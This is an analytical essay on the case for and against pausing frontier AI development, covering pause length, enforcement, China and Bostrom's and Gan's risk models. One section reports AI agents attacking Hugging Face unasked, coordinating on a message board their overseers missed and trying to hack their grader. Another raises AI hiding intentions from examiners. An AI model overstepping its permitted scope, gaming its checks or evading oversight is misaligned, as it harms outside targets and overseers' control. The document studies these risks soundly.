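Matthew Barnett, also writing in 2023, objected to long pauses but was unsure about short ones. He estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that society would restrict advanced AI for more than ten years beyond what would otherwise happen, with no fixed end date. Such a ban might begin as a temporary measure. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended part of its nuclear industry for three months, and the suspension became part of a plan to close every plant. Regulation can also amount to a ban without a formal prohibition. Building nuclear plants is legal in the United States, but capacity there had barely grown since 1990.

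He expected an AI pause to be especially hard to end. If the law required companies to prove that a new system was safe, they might fail for decades, because a system could hide its intentions from its examiners. Compute overhang would add to the problem, because the longer the pause lasted, the bigger the jump people would expect when it ended, and the more reason they would have to keep extending it. But extension isn't inevitable, since some moratoria have ended quickly, including the one that biologists adopted on recombinant DNA research in 1974.

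Keeping a ban in place for decades would also take a great deal of power. Barnett compared AI to tax havens, which persist because countries gain so much by not cooperating, and he thought the gain from AI would be far larger. Enforcement would get harder every year. Computing prices have halved every two to three years since 1945, so a ban that made chips ten times as expensive would lose its effect within about a decade. If better training methods meant that the computation needed for training also halved every nine months, a rate Barnett cites from image recognition, the ban would lose its effect in about two years.

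Barnett thought that human-level AI might eventually take only about $10^{24}$ FLOP to train, an amount of compute that cost around $1 million in 2023. This is also the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, so if he is right, the treaty would eventually depend on its ban on research into better methods. Barnett thought that enforcing such a ban worldwide would probably take a global police state, and he expected the damage to a country's institutions and culture to outlast the pause.

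Belrose shared this fear and so opposed both kinds of pause. She thought a global pause was unlikely because every country would gain by staying out or cheating. If governments did achieve one, she expected that the power needed to enforce it would increase the risk of permanent tyranny enough to outweigh the pause's benefits.

Supporters of a treaty can answer that enforcement need not reach everyone, since few people can do the forbidden research, and that control of chip factories would slow the fall in prices that Barnett assumes. This answer is good for a pause of a few years but gets weaker over several decades, as more people learn the methods and ordinary devices become powerful enough. Racing could also end in tyranny if the winner used decisive AI to rule everyone else, so the case against a pause should count only the risk of tyranny that the pause adds. Barnett agreed that an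 AI catastrophe would be worse than a police state. He opposed a long ban because he thought the evidence for a catastrophe was weak, partly because GPT-4 seemed to understand and act on most of human morality.

Barnett also thought that supporters of long delays understated the harm of waiting. The philosopher Nick Bostrom concluded that, for a utilitarian, a one-percentage-point reduction in existential risk could be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Barnett replied that this treats people alive today as replaceable and assumes that distant descendants would use the future as well as we would. He found the second assumption strange in people who believe human values are fragile. The 70-against-50 comparison in the previous section has a similar weakness, because it gives the deaths during the wait a weight of only 1 percent. Someone who gave them a weight of more than about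 29 percent would reject the wait even without a rival.

### How far the estimates must move

The table changes one estimate at a time from the base case in the first section. In every row but the last, the handover probability is zero, so no rival gains from the pause. A lasting tyranny counts as a total loss, as does losing control of AI.

| Estimate | Base case | The pause is harmful if the estimate is |
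|---|---|---|
| Misalignment risk at full speed | 20% | below 8% |
| Share of that risk that the pause removes | 25% | below 10% |
| Risk added by compute overhang and a tighter race | 2 points | above 5 points |
| Added chance of a lasting tyranny | 0 | above 3.6% |
| Handover probability | 0 | above 6% |

Someone who puts misalignment risk as low as Trump does can reject a pause without any argument about China, because on these figures a pause would remove too little risk to justify one. If AI is that safe, it is presumably fairly safe in Chinese hands too. Almost all the harm from a Chinese victory would then come from how China's government used AI that worked as intended.

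Johnson's position, which accepts some danger, depends on how likely a handover is and how bad it would be. If misalignment risk is 20 percent and a Chinese victory is as bad as losing control, a 3.6 percent chance of a handover is enough to make the pause harmful. If a successful Chinese-led future were as good as an American one, the threshold would be 23 percent, and the only reason left to fear a handover would be that China might be less careful.

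## The case for slowing down only as far as the lead allows

A developer that is ahead can use part of its lead to work on safety and still finish first. People who hold this middle position agree with opponents of a pause that the leader should not fall behind. But they think a month of delay is worth far more shortly before AI becomes dangerous than years earlier, so the leader should wait until then to slow down.

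### The surgical pause

In 2023, Scott Alexander called this plan the "surgical pause" in Astral Codex Ten. The pause starts just before someone builds dangerous AI, when alignment researchers have the strongest models to study. It lasts almost as long as the leader's lead, to give safety research as much time as possible without letting the rival win. A single leading lab could do this without a law or a treaty, though cooperation from others would allow a longer pause. OpenAI and an earlier version of DeepMind had promised something like it, and Alexander found some of these promises more believable than others.

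Nobody knows exactly when AI will become dangerous or how far behind the rival is. Supporters of the surgical pause answered that the leader should be very cautious about both estimates, but a short lead makes that hard. Suppose the lead is six months and experts disagree by a year about when the danger begins. A leader that stops at the earliest plausible date will have to start again before the latest one, with no lead left. If it waits longer, it may already have built the dangerous system. Alexander pointed out that in 2023 the idea mostly counted against pausing immediately, though he thought short, carefully tailored pauses could make AI much more likely to go well.

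### Why Amodei changed his mind

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers would not have known what to do with the time. Models then could not act coherently as agents and were capable of little deception or hacking. Slowing down to study their alignment felt to him like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. Alexander makes the same argument about timing, but Amodei adds that the right time has come.

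He was convinced by the speed of recent AI progress and by his alarm at the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems now help to build their successors. If progress keeps speeding up, developers could go from models they can study safely to dangerous ones within months, which would leave little time for a pause that starts late.

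His September essay proposes three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in the same way. Anthropic committed itself to this step alone and has since begun working with such evaluators.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
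- The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance. Meanwhile the US keeps its export controls.

Under Amodei's plan, companies would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. In November, he called a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable" and gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. His opposition to a pause therefore depends partly on his estimate of misalignment risk, and a high enough estimate would reverse it.

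Amodei's November essay also outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI improving itself without human limits), and pacing. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes him as wanting to slow AI by "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" without matching improvements in safety. His version of pacing therefore includes a conditional pause, which would apply only to developers whose safety work had fallen behind when they reached a threshold, and would last until they caught up.

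The plan assumes that the US is far enough ahead to slow down somewhat. Amodei's answer to worries about China is that the US has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz (2026) reports this answer and agrees with it in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, also thinks the US has enough of a lead to pace development, because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. Lifland, however, thinks the lead is far too short to make the risk very small.

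### What Anthropic has delayed

Anthropic has delayed the start of pretraining for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Amodei said no specific incident prompted the delay, and that the company wanted time to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that more than 100 technical employees who had worked on pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference are moving to alignment and related projects. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones, as Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*.

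The delay covers only pretraining, and the company's other research and development continues (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January*, 2026). If the AI Futures Project's estimate for this kind of delay is right, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Moving staff could matter more because it takes people away from capability research and adds them to safety research, but the effect depends on how many remain in capability research. The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei suggests for much stronger models.

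Anthropic is using up whatever lead it has over other American companies. The US lead over China hardly changes as long as OpenAI and Google continue. The most likely harm is that a less careful American company gets ahead, and Alexander warned in 2023 that the companies most concerned about safety are the most likely to hold back. Most people who fear a Chinese victory would value an American competitor's success nearly as much as Anthropic's, so losing the lead to one does much less harm than the handover in the base case. It still raises misalignment risk if the competitor takes fewer precautions.

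Amodei also wants Anthropic near the front because he hopes for a "race to the top", in which other companies copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. He admits that this works better for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field, but he says the approach works to some extent from behind. Mowshowitz takes this last point as a reason for Anthropic not to race so hard, since he thinks even its practices are far from good enough. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic could slow down further and lose only part of its influence.

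### How long people alive today should wait

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) also gives a mathematical version of the idea of saving delay for the end. Bostrom asks when launching superintelligence would be best for people alive today, setting aside the effects on future generations. He compares the choice to that of a patient with a fatal heart condition who must decide whether and when to have a risky operation. Waiting may bring a better surgeon, but the patient may die first.

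The simplest model offers a choice between launching now and never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. At that age about 0.07 percent of people die each year, which corresponds to a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If a launch kills everyone with probability $x$, it raises life expectancy when

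$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40, \quad \text{that is, when } x < 97\%$$

More generally, let $m_0$ and $m_1$ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and $w_0$ and $w_1$ the quality of life before and after. The condition is then

$$x < 1-\frac{w_0\,m_1}{w_1\,m_0}$$

The 97 percent limit comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to each life, the limit would be 33 percent, or 67 percent if life also became twice as good.

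Never launching is an extreme alternative, so Bostrom next lets the launch wait while safety research lowers the risk at a steady rate $\lambda$. A risk that starts at $P_0$ has fallen to $P = P_0e^{-\lambda t}$ after $t$ years, and the expected number of remaining years of life is

$$E(t)=\frac{1-e^{-m_0t}}{m_0}+e^{-m_0t}\,\bigl(1-P_0e^{-\lambda t}\bigr)\,\frac{1}{m_1}$$

The first term counts the years that people live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of surviving until the launch by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. Waiting stops being worthwhile when

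$$\lambda P = m_0(1-P)-m_1$$

On the left is the risk that another year of research would remove. On the right is the chance that a person dies in that year and misses a launch that would have succeeded, minus a small amount for the value of the year itself. Solving for $P$ gives the risk at which to launch:

$$P^*=\frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+\lambda}$$

For example, if the risk starts at 20 percent and research removes a tenth of what remains each year, the best time to launch in the model is after eight months, when the risk has fallen to 18.6 percent. If research halves the risk every year, the best wait is 2.6 years, which brings the risk down to 3.4 percent. If research removes only 1 percent of the risk a year, it is best to launch at once, even at a risk of 50 percent. The longest waits come when the risk is very high and research is slow but still useful.

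The later versions of the model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show how sensitive the eight-month wait is to its assumptions. Valuing each future year 3 percent less than the one before lengthens the wait to 2.6 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the wait falls to zero. If, in addition, extra years count for less the longer a life already is, the wait is 1.1 years. When research halves the risk every year, the same changes only move the wait between 1.9 and 2.6 years.

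### The cost of waiting

The model accounts for deaths during the delay with $m_0$, a constant death rate. A life expectancy of 40 years gives a rate of 2.5 percent a year, which would mean 200 million annual deaths among 8 billion people. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8 percent. The constant rate gives the right average lifetime but puts too many deaths in the first years, when most people alive today are still fairly young.

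This matters a great deal for short delays. With 0.8 percent in the formula, the eight-month wait becomes about 11 years. In the version with discounting and a life twice as good afterwards, the recommended wait rises from zero to about two years.

If a pause postponed superintelligence by six weeks, about seven million people would die in that time at the actual death rate. To save as many lives on average, the pause would have to lower the chance of superintelligence killing everyone by a little less than 0.1 percentage points. This probably overstates the loss, because it assumes that superintelligence would end nearly all deaths on the day of its launch, and new treatments take time to reach everyone. A pause of a few weeks therefore needs to reduce the risk only slightly to be worthwhile for people alive today. On the same assumptions, more than 600 million people would die during a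 ten-year pause, and it would have to reduce the risk by around 8 percentage points to save as many.

### Why the best pause comes late

In the models so far, a year of safety research removes the same share of the risk whenever it happens. Bostrom then divides the time before launch into two phases. The first lasts until developers have an AGI system they could deploy. The second is a deliberate pause between then and large-scale deployment.

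In the first phase, researchers can study only precursors to the system that matters, but in the second they can test and correct the system itself and use it to help with safety work. Bostrom assumes the risk in the second phase falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years and 25 percent a year for the next year. By then the easy problems have been solved, and the rate drops to 5 or 10 percent a year for five years and 2 percent a year after that.

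The table gives the best pause length when research progresses at 5 percent a year in both the first phase and the five slower years of the second. It uses his standard assumptions about discounting, quality of life and the value of extra years.

| Risk if AGI were launched today | Best pause if AGI is available now | Best pause if AGI is five years away |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none |
| 5% | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |
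| 20% | 1.3 years | 9.4 months |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 2.2 years |

A brief pause does well in Bostrom's model because safety research lowers the risk fastest in the first months. If AGI is available now and the risk is 20 percent, 1.3 years of research lower it to 10.5 percent. Another five years would lower it only to 8.1 percent, while people continued to die. Many of the best pauses last exactly 0.3, 1.3 or 6.3 years, the points where the assumed rate of progress drops. The lengths therefore depend largely on a schedule that Bostrom chose as an illustration. If safety research were slow even with the finished system available, most of the advantage of waiting until late to pause would disappear.

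The result does not depend much on the inflated death rate. Bostrom also tries a case in which the death rate before launch falls to the very low level he expects afterward. With AGI available now and a 20 percent risk, the best pause is still 1.3 years. If the world instead becomes more dangerous and the death rate doubles, the best pause shrinks to 6.6 months.

Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly until AGI exists and pausing afterward, whereas Amodei wants to slow down before it exists. If AGI is five years away and the risk is 20 percent, the best plan in Bostrom's model is to build AGI at once, if possible, and then pause for 1.3 years. Research during the five years before AGI would at first reduce the risk by only about one percentage point a year, too little to justify the delay in the model. Bostrom and Amodei could still agree if current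 models are already similar enough to the final system for researchers to learn most of what they need from them, as Amodei's remark about a gold mine suggests.

Bostrom also considers a developer that does not know how risky its system is and tests it repeatedly. This developer should launch early if the tests go well and wait if they do not. With AGI five years away, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2 to 17.3 percent. The gain is small because the assumed tests can rarely distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one.

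None of these models includes a competing developer. In his policy discussion, Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use its lead to pause, because such a pause needs no enforcement and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. He warns that the leader is only a few months ahead and that it is unclear who the leader is. If the US and China were level, he thinks they might both suspend large training runs for a fixed time, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres stood idle. He worries more about government moratoria. One that came too early could make people unwilling to pause again when it would help, and one that exempted national security could move AI work into the military.

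The base case assumes that a pause removes a quarter of the risk. In Bostrom's schedule, a 3.6-month pause removes 30 percent and a 1.3-year pause removes 48 percent. With his figures substituted and the others unchanged, and with deaths during the wait counted against the pause, the break-even handover probability is about 8 percent for the shorter pause and 12 percent for the longer one, compared with 6 percent in the base case. The longer pause is not necessarily better, because a rival is much more likely to catch up in 1.3 years than in 3.6 months.

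### Objections to the model

In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's conclusion reckless. He objects that the paper counts only people alive today and measures their interests by well-being, even though many of them care about what happens after their deaths. He expects that most people would reject a 1,000-year life if it came with even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030, but he cites no survey to support this guess. He also criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent, and argues that nobody should take such a gamble with everyone's lives unless at least a solid majority of the world's population agrees.

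Bostrom answered similar complaints in the discussion below *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He said the view he had analysed was one part of a plausible ethics, and that he did not endorse it as a whole. On who should decide, he replied that a patient makes the final choice about surgery but can still use an analysis of the risks. Häggström expected the first answer and thinks it lets Bostrom disown conclusions that policymakers may take literally. The paper states its limits and says it does not support any particular policy by itself, but it ends with a slogan that many readers will take as advice.

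One of the paper's footnotes says that the probability of doom can also stand for the share of humanity that dies at launch. Another critic applies this to a technology that would certainly kill 97 percent of people and let the other 3 percent live for 1,400 years. The average remaining life would be $0.03 \times 1400 = 42$ years, compared with 40 if nobody used it. Under the simplest model, using it is therefore better, although almost everyone would call that mass murder.

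Bostrom replied that 97 percent is only the level of risk at which life expectancy stops rising, and does not show that such a risk is acceptable. He added that killing people in a lottery may differ morally from letting a technology develop, and that it would leave survivors and victims with very unequal lives. He also pointed out that his later models account for extra years being worth less to someone who already has many. But this correction is weak, since applying his medium value to the simple choice lowers the limit only from 97 to about 93 percent.

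The critic makes the same argument against the later models, with less extreme numbers. If the risk starts at 50 percent and research removes 5 percent of it a year, the best time to launch under the timing formula is after about nine years, when the risk is still 32 percent. In expected years of life, launching then is equivalent to killing about 2.5 billion of today's 8 billion people for the benefit of the rest. Anyone who cares at all about future generations should find the launch worse, because it risks extinction, while the killing would leave survivors who could have children.

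### Counting future generations

In the discussion of the paper, some critics argued that few people care only about their own lifetimes, since governments plan for nuclear waste over centuries and any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile. Another participant answered that falling birth rates and the low priority of climate policy show that concern for future generations is weak in practice. How much people care about those generations matters for the length of a pause, because it changes what they lose by waiting.

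If future generations count as much as people alive today, the deaths during the delay weigh little, and the main cost of waiting is the chance that something else, such as an engineered pandemic, ruins the future before AI can help prevent it. Bostrom refers to a 2021 model by D. Binder that sets this background danger against the risk of the launch. If the background danger is $b$ a year and safety research makes steady progress as before, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

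$$P^*=\frac{b}{b+\lambda}$$

Alexander's estimate of at least a 50 percent chance of death or severe decline within a century corresponds to a $b$ of about 0.7 percent a year. If the starting risk is 20 percent and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best wait is 11 years. That is no longer than the best wait for people alive today, because their actual death rate is nearly equal to this $b$. But Alexander expects most of the danger to come generations from now. If $b$ is only 0.1 percent a year for the next few decades, the best wait is 29 years.

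The result also depends on when safety research makes progress. On Bostrom's schedule with AGI available now, the risk falls quickly at first and then slowly. A background danger of 0.7 percent then makes the best pause 1.3 years, the same as in his own table, even though future generations count in full. With a danger of 0.1 percent, the best pause is about 33 years. Someone who values the far future can therefore support a short pause only if other dangers are serious or further research would achieve little.

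If the best pause lasts only a few months, the leader may be able to take all of it and still finish first, as Amodei hopes. But no developer has a lead of 30 years. If the best pause lasts decades, the leader should pause for as long as its lead safely allows, and any further delay has to come from an agreement with its rivals.

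## How much misalignment risk extra time removes

The calculations so far have used both the risk of misalignment if the leader continues at full speed and the share of that risk a pause removes. If safety research hardly works, a pause does little good however great the danger is, so someone can expect disaster without wanting a pause. People often miss this because they merge the two numbers. Removing a twentieth of a 75 percent risk lowers it by less than 4 percentage points, while removing half of a 10 percent risk lowers it by 5.

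The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, distinguishes the ability to hold AI back from the ability to build it safely and the ability to tell how dangerous it is (Carlsmith, 2026, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*). A pause holds AI back, but it lowers misalignment risk only if people get better at building AI safely in the meantime.

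### How high the risk is

The AI Futures Project's 75 and 40 percent figures come from a worked example in its August proposal for domestic pacing, which gives them only "for the sake of example". In the example, outside assessors estimate that at full speed it takes 18 months to get from the Automated Coder (AI that fully automates coding) to AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The 75 percent is the chance of an irreversible AI takeover in that time. The 40 percent applies if the government caps the risk each company may run, which for three companies comes to roughly 1 percent a month each. The project says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of progress and the difficulty of alignment, and notes that an existing outside risk report on AI companies contains no numerical estimates.

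AI researchers gave much lower figures in 2023, when Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them. One question asked for the probability that AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. Other versions produced similar medians, with one at 10 percent, according to the *FAQ* from AI Impacts, which ran the survey. Depending on the wording, 38 to 51 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

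Some researchers objected to the questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Tim van Erven, who took part and regretted it, as calling them "baseless speculation about human extinction without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen. The answers are also three years old. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in late summer 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 20 of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading labs.

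Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3 percent of researchers were most worried about out-of-control AI threatening human existence. This figure doesn't show how likely researchers think such a disaster is, since someone could give it a 10 percent chance and still worry more about a problem that is already happening.

Individual estimates are far higher. According to Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, puts the risk of extinction at about 50 percent, with no stated time horizon. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70 percent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has given a figure of at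 least 99 percent, but also points out that there is no scientific way to determine the odds.

Part of this spread comes from people answering different questions. The base case needs the risk at full speed, which is what Williams estimates. A researcher who answers 5 percent in a survey may expect governments or companies to slow down if AI starts to look dangerous, or may doubt that AI will become so powerful. Either way, 5 percent is lower than that person's estimate would be for a full-speed race to decisive AI. The audience at the Harvard event in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* answered a version of the survey question that mentioned "unimpeded" AI development, and their mean answer before the event was 50.5 percent. But people who attend an evening on AI risk are probably more worried than most, so the wording may explain only a little of the difference.

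### The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident

The July incident at OpenAI is evidence from real systems, but people disagree about how much it proves. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had trained models for months while they had access to what was effectively a shared message board, and noticed this only after the hack. Amodei adds that agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to break into the program that graded their work.

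He answers two reasons for dismissing the incident. The first is that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. He replies that a more capable swarm that was no better aligned could have done catastrophic damage, and he worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The second is that a single company made a mistake. He replies that similar but milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

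Neither reply gives a probability, and the incident cannot by itself bring sceptics and pessimists together. Suppose both agree that such an incident is three times as likely if AI is going to escape control as if it is not. A sceptic who started at 5 percent should then move to about 14 percent, and a pessimist who started at 75 percent should move to 90. Both would be more worried, but the gap between them would widen slightly, from 70 to about 76 percentage points.

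It is also unclear from the incident how much a pause would help. Mowshowitz takes it as bad news about both alignment and the labs' supervision of their models. If poor supervision was the main cause, companies could fix much of the problem within weeks by isolating test machines and reading what agents write to one another. If training gave the models unintended aims, better supervision would only contain the problem, and removing it could take years of research.

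### Gan's model of the takeoff

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has published several papers that turn the AI Futures Project's example into a model. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes the model most plainly. It covers the 18 months between the project's two milestones and assigns catastrophe a hazard, which is the chance per month that it happens if it has not happened yet. The monthly hazards over the period add up to a total $H$, and the probability of catastrophe is $1-e^{-H}$. A probability of 75 percent corresponds to $H = 1.39$.

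The hazard has two sources:

- State hazard comes from operating a model of a given capability. A model in use has repeated chances to act against its developers, so this danger grows with every month that passes.
- Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how far capability advances and is the same whether the advance is fast or slow.

Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, $S$, which reduces both. If $A$ is the state hazard at the current capability level, $B$ the step hazard for each unit of capability gained, and $v$ the speed of progress, then

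$$\text{hazard per month} = (A + Bv)\,e^{-S}$$

Without $S$, slowing down would make things worse. A lab that moves at half speed takes twice as long to reach each new level. Its total step hazard stays the same because the overall capability gain is the same, but its total state hazard doubles. Slowing down therefore helps only if researchers learn enough in the extra months. In one of Gan's examples, companies cut their capability research enough to delay the end of the takeoff by a year. If safety research achieves nothing, the delay raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

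A pause stops step hazard, but state hazard continues at the existing model's level. In Gan's calibration, ordinary safety work adds 0.086 to $S$ each month, which removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. After a year, $S$ has grown by 1.03, and the hazard at any given capability level is $e^{-1.03}$, or about 36 percent, of what it would have been.

The value of pausing for one more month is the future hazard that the new knowledge removes, minus the hazard from the existing model during that month. At the start of the takeoff, a month's pause removes $0.086 \times 1.39 = 0.119$ and adds only 0.002, because the first models are not very dangerous. The net value falls as capability rises. Three quarters of the hazard falls in the last three months of a full-speed takeoff. From about month 16, a pause with ordinary safety work does more harm than good, because the existing model is already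 dangerous and little of the takeoff remains for new knowledge to make safer.

A lab can learn faster if it moves chips from capability research to safety research. Gan assumes diminishing returns, so raising safety research's share of a lab's compute from 5 to 55 percent makes that research only about 2.2 times as productive. Such a pause, lasting one year at the start of the takeoff, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. If the lab instead uses all the freed compute to serve customers and does no dedicated safety research, it still learns from watching its models, but at half the ordinary rate.

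### Where the 36 percent comes from

Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes, so Gan infers it from the AI Futures Project's example. He represents the capped-risk regime as a one-year pause at the start of the takeoff, with ordinary safety work continuing and no growth in compute. He then calculates that safety research must have a productivity of 8.3 percent a month for the risk to fall from 75 to 40 percent. He calls this figure the fitted productivity.

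The 36 percent figure is therefore the project's own 40 percent judgement in different units, so their agreement is not evidence that either is right. Gan also converted a judgement about a system of risk caps into one about a pause. If the project had written 60 percent instead of 40, the same method would have given 3.6 percent a month, less than half the fitted productivity.

We can still use the model to see what different productivities would imply. The table applies Gan's formula for a one-year pause with ordinary safety work to three starting risks. The last column puts the results for a 20 percent starting risk into the base case from the first section, including its 2 points for compute overhang.

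| Safety productivity | 75% risk falls to | 20% risk falls to | 5% risk falls to | Break-even handover probability at 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the fitted value | 17% | 3% | 0.7% | 25% |
| Fitted value | 40% | 8% | 1.9% | 18% |
| Half | 57% | 13% | 3.1% | 10% |
| A quarter | 67% | 16% | 4.0% | 4% |
| Zero | 76% | 20.4% | 5.1% | none, since the pause only adds risk |

At the fitted productivity, the pause removes 47 percent of a 75 percent risk but 60 percent of a 20 percent risk. When danger is very high, a catastrophe could happen in so many ways that preventing most of them still leaves a good chance of one. Combining a risk level from one source with the share removed from another can therefore be misleading. The AI Futures Project's fall from 75 to 40 percent, for example, implies that a pause would remove more than 47 percent of a lower risk.

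The base case assumed that a pause removes a quarter of a 20 percent risk. That would take just under four months at the fitted productivity, but about 16 months at a quarter of that productivity, which is longer than the project's estimate of about a year for China to catch up. The 18 percent threshold in the table applies to a one-year pause, which would also use up about all of that time.

A lab can reduce some of the risk without extra time. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026), a lab moves compute from its customers to safety research and leaves capability research alone, so every new capability still arrives on schedule. Customers lose the equivalent of about two months of services at the average level during the takeoff. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the danger starts lower.

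This makes a pause less valuable than a comparison with full speed suggests. At the fitted productivity, a one-year pause cuts a 25 percent risk to 10 percent, removing 15 points. If the lab would have spent the extra compute on safety anyway, lowering the risk to 14 percent without a pause, the same pause removes only about 9 points. Supporters of a pause can reply that companies have little commercial reason to divert compute from paying customers, so the comparison with full speed may be the realistic one.

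### Can a regulator promise both safety and speed?

Governments that worry about China may want to limit both the danger and the delay. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, examines whether they can promise both without knowing how productive safety research is. Gan's ceiling on the monthly hazard is 4.9 percent for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. The deadline allows each capability to arrive at most 12 months later than it would at full speed.

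The calculation goes as follows:

1. Without any safety knowledge, operating the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, high enough to make a catastrophe within one month 94 percent likely. This is about 57 times the ceiling.
2. Safety knowledge must therefore halve the hazard 5.8 times.
3. If a lab put all its compute into safety research, one halving would take 2.9 months at the fitted productivity, so the lab would need at least 17.2 months.
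4. The full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months, and the deadline allows 12 more, which makes 30 in all.
5. The two promises are compatible only if productivity is at least $17.2/30$, or 0.57, of the fitted value.

No rule can beat this limit, because it already assumes the fastest possible learning for all 30 months. In practice a lab must also use some compute to build the stronger models. Under Gan's solution, which he calls learn-then-replay, the lab puts all its compute into safety for a year and does not advance capability. It then follows the original development path exactly one year late. Because it has much more compute by then, it can keep up with that path using one eighth of its compute instead of half, and it puts the rest into safety.

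This policy meets both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value, which Gan calls its productivity bound. The remaining risk of catastrophe is 8 percent at that bound and 2 percent at the full fitted productivity. Customers receive nothing for two and a half years. If the lab returns to its ordinary 5 percent for safety after the first year, the policy requires productivity of 1.08 times the fitted value, so it fails at the fitted value itself. Gan's results do not establish whether any policy works when productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 of the fitted value.

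A modest drop in productivity can thus turn a very good outcome into one where a regulator can't meet both the ceiling and the deadline. If productivity is half the fitted value, slowing development just enough to stay under the ceiling causes 25 months of delay. If it is a quarter, the delay is 52 months. Keeping to the ceiling would then give a rival more than four years, while keeping to the deadline would mean accepting more danger.

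The bounds look more precise than they are. Gan chose the ceiling so that this slowing rule uses exactly one year at the fitted productivity, so the two promises are compatible there by construction. The ceiling is also a weak guarantee. A lab that stayed at the ceiling of 4.9 percent a month for 30 months would have a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, about the same as at full speed. The risk under learn-then-replay is low because the hazard stays far below the ceiling most of the time.

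Gan also assumes that what researchers learn from early models fully protects against later ones. If half of this knowledge becomes useless as capability rises, learn-then-replay needs higher productivity than the fitted value. Belrose doubts the same assumption, objecting that researchers learn little without new models.

This favours a late pause in Bostrom's model, but in Gan's it gives a late pause at most a small advantage. Gan compares starting dates for a one-year pause in which research compute moves to safety. Even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the takeoff, the best time to pause is still the beginning. If half of the early knowledge also fades, the best start moves to month 9, but waiting until then only lowers the remaining risk from 30 to 27 percent. The models differ because Bostrom places all the danger at the launch, so building AGI before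 pausing adds no risk, while in Gan's model every step towards the final system is itself dangerous.

### One or two years, or many

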